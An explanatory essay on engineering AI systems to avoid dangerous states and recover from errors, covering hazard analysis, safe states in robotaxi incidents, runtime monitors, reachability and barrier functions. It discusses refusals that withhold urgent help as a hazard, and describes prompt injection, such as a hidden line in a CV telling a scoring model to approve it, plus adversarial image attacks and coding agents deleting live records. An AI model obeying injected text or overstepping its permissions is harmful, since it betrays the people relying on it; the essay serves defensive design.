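# Designing AI systems to avoid dangerous states and recover from errors

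## Why design for avoidance and recovery

Engineers who design an AI system for avoidance and recovery assume that its model will sometimes be wrong. They arrange the rest of the system so that the model's errors seldom lead to harm, and so that operators or other software can limit and repair the damage when they do. The alternative is to improve the model until it gives a correct output for every input it could meet, but nobody has shown that any of the large models that now read images or text does this. Older safety-critical fields do not expect perfection either. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, explains that safety in these fields means keeping risk below a level that society tolerates, and that risk depends on how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Designers can therefore lower risk by reducing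 either. By 2022, rigorous engineering of this kind had brought the fatality risk of commercial jets down to 0.11 per million flights.

The vocabulary comes mostly from control engineering and fault-tolerant computing. A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written rules, such as the pedestrian detector in a self-driving car or the language model in an agent that manages a company's database. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with some conditions in the world, leads to harm. A car travelling at speed with mud on its camera is in a hazardous state even when the road ahead is empty. The *failure set* contains the states that the design must never enter, such as a collision or a deleted database. The *safe set* contains the states from which some course of action can still keep the system out of the failure set permanently.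 Some states are in neither set. A car two metres from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no braking or steering can prevent the collision, so a safeguard has to act while the system is still in the safe set. A *safe state* is more specific than a state in the safe set. It is a condition that the system can move to and stay in without causing harm when it can no longer do its task, such as being parked in a lay-by.

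Developers design and test a system for a certain range of conditions, its *operational domain*. In use, it may encounter data unlike its training data, which is called *distribution shift*. A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether the system may continue as it is. If the monitor detects that the main component must stop, a simpler *fallback controller* takes over. Engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*. When a full stop is unnecessary, the system can continue with reduced function (*graceful degradation*), or the model can decline to answer or act because it is too uncertain (*abstention*). Once damage has occurred, a *rollback* returns the system to a saved earlier state, called a checkpoint. Where an exact reversal is impossible, a *compensating action*, such as a refund, offsets the earlier one.

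### DeepMind's division of 2018

In September 2018 DeepMind started a safety research blog, whose first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 ICLR workshop, used the same three categories. It described specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system's activity before and during operation. A cleaning robot has a specification problem if its designers reward it for leaving no visible dirt and it learns to push the dirt under a rug. It has a robustness problem if it cleans well until it encounters its first glass table, and an assurance problem if it goes wrong and its owner can neither tell nor switch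 it off.

DeepMind researchers had drawn part of this distinction a year earlier, in a testable form. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) built a suite of small simulated environments for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Each environment has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that scores the behaviour the designers want. The problem is one of specification if the two differ, and one of robustness if they agree but the agent still does badly.

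According to Analytics India Magazine, the 2018 post split robustness into prevention, which means avoiding risks, and recovery, which means stabilising or degrading gracefully after an error. This is wider than the usual meaning in machine learning research, where a robust model keeps giving the right answer when someone disturbs its input. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is also closer to the wider meaning, describing robustness as continued operation within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. A car that fails to recognise an overturned lorry but still brakes for it is robust only in the wider sense.

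Avoidance and recovery also draw on assurance, because the workshop put monitoring and interruptibility (a person's ability to stop an agent) in that category. They help least with specification. If an agent has a badly chosen goal, safeguards can prevent some of the harm, but mostly the kinds its designers thought of.

### Four strategies from safety engineering

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) look for machine learning counterparts to four safety strategies that Möller and Hansson had collected from across engineering. They define safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty where outcomes are bad enough to count as harm. Risk is an expected loss, which can be calculated when the probabilities are available. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown because information is missing.

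Ordinary training aims only to find a function h with low risk, which is the expected loss R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y is the correct output and L measures how wrong a prediction is. Nobody knows the true distribution of X and Y, so the training procedure minimises the average loss over m examples instead, (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ). Varshney and Alemzadeh describe problems that this substitution can hide. The examples may come from a different distribution than the cases in use. Even if they come from the right one, they may leave large regions almost empty, where the output depends on the assumptions built into the type of model. And a clinic that uses the model on only forty patients may see losses far above the expected value, which is an average over endless cases.

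| Strategy | What engineers do | Example from another field | Example from a learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Remove the hazard instead of controlling it | An airship without hydrogen | A model that people can read, without inputs that have no causal link to the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Leave room between the expected load and the load that causes failure | The safety factor of a mechanical structure | Training for the worst case within a range of possible data distributions |
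| Safe fail | Make sure that the system stays safe when it fails at its task | An electrical fuse | The reject option: the model gives no prediction and a person takes the case |
| Procedural safeguards | Add measures outside the core function | Audits and posted warnings | Open training data, which outsiders can search for hazards |

Varshney and Alemzadeh illustrate inherently safe design with a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on decision rules that people could read, and by reading them found that a few predictive features reflected contracts that tied staff to IBM for a fixed time after it bought their company. This pattern in the past data would not have held in future. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count explaining an opaque model afterwards as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.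 This mostly rules out the strategy for large neural networks themselves, but a designer can still apply it to the surrounding system by leaving out a dangerous tool or permission.

Safety reserves can be expressed mathematically. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the data in use, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h if θ holds, and R\*(θ) for the lowest risk that anyone could reach knowing θ. A robust training method picks h to keep small either the largest value of R(h, θ)/R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor, or the largest value of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety margin. The National Academies warn that a single robust model may be extremely conservative and so perform poorly. The behaviour of the whole system can also provide a reserve. For example, the National Academies suggest that if a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the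 car should slow down and move closer, and give the object a very large margin if it is new and looks capable of moving.

The reject option can miss unusual inputs. Software usually triggers it when an input lies near the decision boundary, where the model's answer flips from one class to another. This works where training examples are dense, but where there are almost none, the position of the boundary is close to arbitrary, and an input far from it can get a confident label with almost no data to support it. The IBM data held one such case, an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine rare combinations like this. Human review takes time, so for systems that act within milliseconds they see only automatic stops as workable, like the dead man's switch on a train. The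 safety of such a stop depends on the state in which it leaves the system.

In DeepMind's terms, inherently safe design and reserves are prevention, and safe fail is a form of recovery. The four strategies contain little about undoing damage. This is a larger subject for software agents, because a designer can sometimes reverse a program's changes to a file, but not a boiler explosion.

### Why no model is correct on every input

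The National Academies compare an accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet, a test in which a program names the object in a photograph, with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems with an algorithmic component. Three errors in a hundred is thirty million times that baseline. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper, and the report describes knowledge as of the end of 2024, but the figure's age hardly affects the argument. A classifier with a tenth as many errors would still have an error rate three million times the baseline. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, makes the same contrast in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent.

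The comparison is rough, since one misread photograph is not an accident and a car sees the same pedestrian in many frames. Still, no plausible correction closes a gap that large, and demonstrating such a low rate by testing would take an enormous amount of operation. The committee concludes that existing learning methods alone cannot close the gap. Engineers therefore have to meet the target with components that fall short of it, for instance by adding fault detection, or radar and lidar (a laser scanner) for when camera recognition fails.

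Checking every possible input is impossible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. A self-driving car combines much larger images with lidar readings. A mathematical proof can cover many inputs at once, and researchers have proved for some networks that no sufficiently small change to an image alters the answer. However, the computation that precise methods need grows exponentially. The National Academies judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use, and saw no feasible way to scale it to foundation models, the very large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and it is not clear how to specify, in terms of pixels, that a picture contains a car.

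An ordinary software component has a written specification. The National Academies observe that for a learned component, the training examples are the specification, and that it will always be incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Developers rely on the model to interpolate sensibly between the examples, but it may have learned a different pattern from the one they intended. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Training also tends to favor common cases over rare ones, because that lowers the average error.

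AI systems can fail when their inputs differ from those they were trained on. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track. Models trained on scans from particular MRI machines lose accuracy on scans from others. Defining the operational domain narrowly gives only limited protection, because in an open environment such as a public road, new kinds of vehicle appear inside the domain too, and software for detecting novelties also makes errors.

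Attackers make failures more likely by searching for inputs that cause them. AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 popularised deep learning, labelled a school bus as an ostrich after a change to the image that people couldn't see. In 2018, researchers got a model to classify stop signs as speed limit signs by putting stickers on them. RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures how accurate image classifiers remain under attack. According to the National Academies, researchers had not raised this accuracy much above 70 percent by the end of 2024. The benchmark's attacks make only small changes to pixels, so they don't include larger changes such as stickers on a sign.

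*Prompt injection* is an attack in which an outsider's text works as an instruction to a language model, because the developer has put instructions and untrusted content in the same prompt. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, an applicant can hide a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that stop the database engine from ever treating a user's text as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it processes the whole prompt as one stream and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. David C calls the models "inherently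 confusable" and concludes that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

Much of his advice is therefore about limiting the harm an attack can do. Designers should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and constrain those actions in ordinary software outside the model. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to a party's own level while it processes that party's material. An assistant reading email from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use. Operators should log tool calls, since failed ones may reveal an attack early. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the application may be a poor use for a language model.

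This is an expert's judgement based on how the models work, and he hedges his long-term forecast. He gives no success rate for attacks, and better training may make success rare. But even a low rate would not give programmers the guarantee they have against SQL injection, particularly when an attacker can keep rewording the attack until it works.

### What better models contribute

Researchers who work on the models themselves can fairly argue that an error that does not happen needs no fallback or repair, and deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet from 26 percent to less than 3 percent. Some harms also cannot be repaired. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The perception system had repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. A better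 classifier might have saved her, as might a rule to slow down for anything the system could not classify consistently.

Safeguards often depend on learned components as well. For example, a driving system that may operate only in clear weather might use a trained vision model to detect fog. If the model misses the fog, the car can leave its operational domain without any alarm. A weak main model also triggers the fallback so often that people get little use out of the system and may be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

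The National Academies hold that learned components will never be perfect and that system design must allow for this, but they also want developers to redesign those components to keep verified levels of accuracy across the whole operational domain. David C likewise recommends marking off untrusted content inside the prompt to make an injection less likely to succeed, and warns readers to beware of any product that claims to stop the attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) takes the opposite position. It objects that surveys of adversarial attacks broadly ignore the design of the larger system, and that even work closer to security practice leaves out the manager's decision about whether the risk is acceptable. This criticism is fair where a designer can change what surrounds the model, but it carries less weight for a car on a public road,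 which has to see however the rest of the system is designed.

In practice, avoidance and recovery compete for money more than they conflict. The National Academies describe a way to balance them. Developers train the system on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy, and use the curve to estimate how much data a given accuracy would need. They then weigh the cost of collecting that data against the cost and complexity of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the design. If designers have worked out beforehand which errors could kill and which would cause a delay, they can require a far lower rate for the deadly ones and weight the training accordingly.

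## Choose the hazards to prevent and the safe state to fall back to

Before designers choose a monitor or a fallback controller, they have to decide what these safeguards must prevent and what state the system should enter when it cannot continue. The answers vary a lot between systems. A driverless taxi carries passengers through a city. A coding agent writes and runs software for a company and can change its production database, the live one that holds customers' orders and accounts. A hospital's scan classifier checks head scans for signs of bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' reading list.

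| System | Failure set | Candidate safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | The car has hit someone or injured a passenger | Parked clear of traffic, with doors that open |
| Coding agent | Customer records are lost for good, or outsiders have them | Stopped, with the unfinished change undone and no write access |
| Scan classifier | A patient with a bleed has waited too long for treatment to help | Ranking switched off, so that radiologists read scans in order of arrival |

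The safe states are only candidates, because each of them can do harm in some circumstances.

### Losses, hazards and unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system can become dangerous. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. The analyst starts by asking everyone with a stake in the system which losses they would not accept, such as a death or a leak of private data. The analyst then uses these losses to derive a list of hazards, usually no more than seven to ten. Each hazard is a condition of the whole system, such as a vehicle getting too close to an obstacle. "Brake failure" does not belong on the list because it is only one possible cause of that hazard.

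A hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as that the vehicle must keep a safe distance. Leveson and Thomas also write conditional constraints. For example, if two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the system must detect this and prevent a collision. For the coding agent, the plain constraint would be that it never changes live records outside its task. The conditional one would be that if the agent does change such records, the company notices and restores them while it still can. Designers need both constraints, the first to avoid the hazard and the second to recover from it.

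In the second step the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback. It chooses the commands using a model of the process's state, which can be wrong. Drawing the loops helps to find accidents in which nothing breaks. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and the leg sensors produced false signals. Engineers expected such signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Systems with learned components can have the same kind of accident. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that a hazard can arise even when every AI in a system operates exactly as its developers trained it.

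The third step is to check how each command could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't be given, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which might not engage on landing, engage during a normal take-off, engage too late after touchdown, or release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Braking is dangerous only in some contexts, so every entry in the analysis has to state the context that makes the command unsafe. The same questions apply to the three systems above.

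| Action | Not given | Wrongly given | Badly timed | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi brakes | It does not brake for a pedestrian | It brakes hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind | It brakes when the pedestrian is already too close | It releases the brakes with the pedestrian still in front |
| The agent changes the database | It leaves a known fault in place, and orders go missing | It deletes the live table instead of a test copy | It deletes the old table before copying the contents | It keeps write access after the task has ended |
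| The classifier marks a scan as urgent | A bleed stays in the routine queue | Healthy scans fill the top of the list | The mark appears hours after the scan | The mark disappears before anyone has read the scan |

In the last step, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the taxi might release its brakes too soon because no sensor can detect a person under the car. Each explanation, called a loss scenario, leads to a design requirement or a test case.

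According to Leveson and Thomas, comparisons with older methods showed that STPA found every cause the others found, and many more, at lower cost. However, Leveson created STPA, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a trial at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Fixing these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is one company's judgement in hindsight.

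### STPA for AI agents

Mylius observes that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a research agent inside an AI company and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that informal discussion might miss.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent used internally by an imaginary AI company, based on real companies' public documents. One hazard they identify is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe action they identify is ordering the agent to stop only after the harmful output. This can happen because staff recognise the problem but approval takes too long, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. In both cases,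 staff eventually give the right order and no component has failed. They also compare a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed of an agent, which can delete a database table in seconds.

Carlucci and colleagues found another gap in the public documents, which identify who may widen an agent's deployment before an audit but not who may narrow it. The companies may have settled this internally, but if they have not, a safe state may be defined without anyone having the authority to order it. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same documents. The team had no operating data, so it does not rank the hazards or claim that any of them occurs in practice.

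A narrower agent allows more exact results. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the steps of STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, although there is no attacker and each tool works as intended. The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice, so the losses to prevent are a leak of private data and a late message. Doshi and colleagues derive two rules that software outside the model can enforce: no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must email every participant after each change.

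Doshi and colleagues then built a formal model of the agent in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result applies only to the formal model, as they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent. It also depends on correct privacy labels. If a calendar tool labels a medical appointment as public, the rules won't keep it private.

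### Stopping, continuing and doing less

A *fail-safe* system goes into a harmless state when something breaks, usually by stopping. A train's air brakes come on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops, so a burst hose stops the train. A *fail-operational* system has to keep working after a fault because it cannot stop safely where it is. Airliners, for example, have more than one engine, hydraulic system and flight computer so that the crew can still reach a runway if one fails. Between these two is *graceful degradation*, in which a system keeps working at a reduced level. An airliner that has lost an engine can fly lower and slower to a nearer airport.

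One machine may need more than one of these. A nuclear reactor's shutdown can be fail-safe, but its cooling has to be fail-operational, because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel after the control rods end the chain reaction. The rods take only seconds, but the decay heat is at first roughly 6 percent of the reactor's full power. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling, and three cores melted.

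The scan classifier is fail-safe as long as the hospital has enough radiologists to manage without it. If managers have cut staff because the software made reading more efficient, switching it off could leave a scan showing a bleed unread for hours, so the hospital would need a second way of finding urgent cases. The coding agent can stop harmlessly between tasks, but if it stops halfway through moving customer records, some of them may end up in neither place. Most databases can prevent this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Designers can add points like this where stopping is harmless, and so make a system fail-safe when it would otherwise have to be fail-operational. The taxi can't stop harmlessly at motorway speed, so its steering, brakes and some of its perception must keep working until it is off the road.

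### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls an automated car's safe state its *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them, but at level 4, the level of a driverless taxi, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without help.

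The definition does not specify how safe the stopping place must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that he has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3. He expects the term to become "mitigated risk condition", a change he regrets and one that may move the standard away from such a minimum.

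A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that even pulling over can be the wrong choice. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to about 11 km/h. According to the recall notice Cruise filed the next month, after California had suspended its driverless permits, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and therefore ordered the car out of traffic. Pulling over is reasonable after most minor collisions, but with a person under the car, the only safe state was to remain stopped.

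### When a whole fleet stops

Staying still has its own hazards. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

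In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that at least one call took 53 minutes to get through. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* that the company knew of 62 stalled cars that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two that first responders moved. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That is consistent with the city's filing, in which the city warned that its own records could not give a complete picture.

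For a single car, waiting for confirmation at a dark junction is a cautious choice. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The safe state relied on a person being free to answer, and during this one event much of the fleet had no one free to do so. Smith noticed in the pictures that some taxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

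ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars need not ask for help at dark traffic lights. This should help in another power cut, but it does less about the risk, raised in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block the streets in an earthquake, flood or fire. The cars must also act on less human advice just when the streets are unusual, so Waymo has accepted some risk at each junction in return for less congestion.

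More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis also stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The police blamed a "system malfunction", according to AP. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger got out alone. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, that some riders were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions. A traffic police officer said in a video cited by GDN Online that the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. The police reported no injuries. These early accounts do not establish what failed, but stopping on an expressway is a poor safe state whatever the cause.

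Leveson and Thomas describe a similar mistake that predates driverless cars. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

Designers can rank several safe states and specify when each applies. A self-driving taxi might first try to reach a parking space, then the hard shoulder, and otherwise stop in its lane with its lights flashing. If a person could be under or against the taxi, it must not move, regardless of the ranking. Designers also need to analyse the fleet as a whole, because it has hazards that analysing one car at a time would not reveal, such as more cars stopping in traffic than the operator can move.

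### The safe state of a language model

Refusing is the nearest thing a language model has to stopping. A refusal does little harm when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, but it may waste minutes that matter when a parent writes that a child has just swallowed a handful of tablets. In STPA's terms, refusing the parent is an action not given, confidently recommending the wrong treatment is an action wrongly given, and waiting until the fifth paragraph to advise calling an ambulance is a badly timed action.

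In this case graceful degradation is better than stopping. The model can put the emergency number first, give the few steps that are right whatever the tablets were, and state what is uncertain. This fallback is harder to build than a refusal because it has to be correct, and it may have to come from the same model that was uncertain. A developer can reduce the problem by having clinicians write the emergency text in advance, though a model or another program still has to detect when to show it.

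The harm from a refusal also depends on what other help is available. An assistant for hospital pharmacists can decline a question about doses and refer the pharmacist to a nearby colleague. Some users of a public chatbot are alone or live far from a doctor, and the chatbot cannot check who they are. Worried parents and people who intend harm ask some of the same questions about dangerous doses, and no single response is safe for both. The list of losses should include harm from refusals and harm from answers, and the developer has to decide how much of the first to accept to prevent the second.

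### Where the list of hazards remains incomplete

Hazard analysis works best when the designer can limit the situations the system will encounter. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, gives the example of a lorry on a freeway. The engineers divide its operational domain into scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in from the left. They list the possible outcomes, including front, side or rear collisions, and set an acceptable risk, here one death in 100 million hours. From this they derive measures such as a minimum following distance, and then requirements for the brakes and the perception system.

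A general-purpose language model has no fixed task and no operational domain of this kind. The same model may answer medical questions, write poems and manage a database, and a user can give it a task that its developer never considered. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with one task because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to state. Responsibility is also divided. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the boundary of the system around the parts that its designers can control, but a model's developer does not control what other companies connect it to. Those companies cannot inspect the model's training, and each party may assume that the other has dealt with a hazard.

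Hazard analysis is useful even when designers cannot foresee every failure, because there are far fewer losses to prevent than ways they can happen. A company cannot foresee every request that might lead its coding agent to delete customer records, but it knows it does not want to lose them, so it can restrict the delete command regardless of the request. This approach works for agents with a known set of tools, but it works less well for text, because whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous may depend on who reads it.

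The list also becomes outdated. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company may replace an agent's model overnight while its monitoring remains calibrated to the old one. The analysis therefore needs repeating whenever the model, its tools or its users change substantially. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses during operation, because they can reveal unlisted kinds of failure before one causes harm.

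## Keep the system out of states it cannot recover from

A safeguard has to act while the system is still in the safe set, which may be well before anything looks wrong. In an example from *Human-AI Safety* (2024), an assistant has to specify a microwave-safe bowl when it gives the instruction, because it may have no later chance to prevent the accident. Designers therefore need to calculate where the safe set ends.

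### The margin and the safety value

The calculation starts with a *margin function* l(s), which gives the distance from a state s to the failure set and is negative inside it. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, l can be the gap in metres. For a shopping agent with a budget, *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) uses the budget minus the total in the cart.

The margin describes only the present. The *safety value* V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever reach if it does everything it can to stay safe:

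V(s) = max over π of ( min over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ) )

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and sₜ is the state at time t. V(s) is the smallest margin the system reaches from state s under the policy that keeps that minimum as large as possible. The safe set contains the states where V(s) ≥ 0. If V(s) is negative, every policy eventually leads to failure.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, and has no room to steer around an obstacle. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m to stop. If the obstacle is 45 m away, the margin is 45 m but the safety value is 45 − 50 = −5 m. The car has left the safe set, although it has not crashed yet. Even with perfect braking, it will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. It should still brake, because a crash at that speed is much less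 severe than one at 20 m/s.

If a wet road halves the car's deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 80 = 90 m to stop. At a distance of 60 m, a safeguard that assumes a dry road calculates V = 10 m, but the true value is −30 m. The safeguard's model of the road is wrong, so the car crosses the true boundary without an alarm. The designer can assume the worst plausible road instead, but then the car keeps a 90 m gap on dry roads too.

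Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much looking ahead helps a safety monitor. They gave a simulated car faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or wasting fuel it needed later, and counted how often it still completed its mission. Without a safeguard, it succeeded in 44 percent of 108 runs. A monitor that checked only the current state detected some of the faults, but success stayed at 44 percent because it often intervened when the mission was already badly compromised. A monitor that simulated each command several steps ahead raised success to 73 percent and intervened about 5 times per run instead of 30. Looking ahead for driving hazards alone gave 48 percent, so the gain also depended on which failures the monitor looked for. The researchers designed both the faults and the test, but Pandya and colleagues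 saw a similar effect when a monitor that judged only the next action left their fallback too little time.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing V for every state in advance. The engineer writes a model of how the state changes, ẋ = f(x, u, d), where x is the state, u is the control input and d is a disturbance of limited size, such as wind. A computer divides the possible states into a grid and sets V equal to l at every point. It then works backwards in time. At each point it asks where the best control and the worst disturbance would take the system next, and lowers V if the value there is smaller. Without disturbances and in discrete time, the finished result satisfies

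V(s) = min { l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

where a is an action. In words, a state is only as safe as its present margin or the best state the system can reach next, whichever is worse.

The states with a negative value form the *backward reachable tube*, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes as the states from which the disturbance can force the system into failure within a set time, whatever the controller does. The calculation also gives the safest action at each point, so the designer gets both a monitor and an emergency policy.

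The guarantee covers every disturbance within the assumed bound, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field. It does not cover a stronger gust or a more slippery road than the model allows. According to the overview, using the method directly is intractable in most cases, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a simple car described by two coordinates and a heading needs a million points. Three more variables bring this to a trillion, and a camera image has thousands of variables.

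### Control barrier functions and backup plans

A *control barrier function* avoids the grid. The designer proposes a function h(x) and promises to keep the system in the set where h(x) ≥ 0. For a system of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the control must satisfy an inequality at every moment, which *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives as

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))

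The left side is the rate at which h changes under the control u. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The system may therefore approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, but must slow its approach as it gets closer and may not cross it.

For the car, let h be the gap minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/(2 × 5), ignoring the delay, and let α(h) = 0.5h. At 20 m/s, the inequality limits the acceleration u to u ≤ h/8 − 5. With a gap of 80 m, h is 40 and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 60 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

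Another controller proposes an action, and a small optimisation program replaces it with the closest permitted action, a change that *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) calls the "minimum perturbation". The program is fast enough to run many times a second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves that a sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the paper's barrier condition keeps the system inside the set.

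Finding h is difficult. The gap alone would not work for the car, because braking changes the speed first and the gap only later, so close to the obstacle no permitted braking would satisfy the inequality. A valid h may also protect a much smaller set than the true safe set. The filter can also stop a system from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that combining the filter with a controller that pulls the system towards a goal can create new resting points elsewhere, where a robot could settle.

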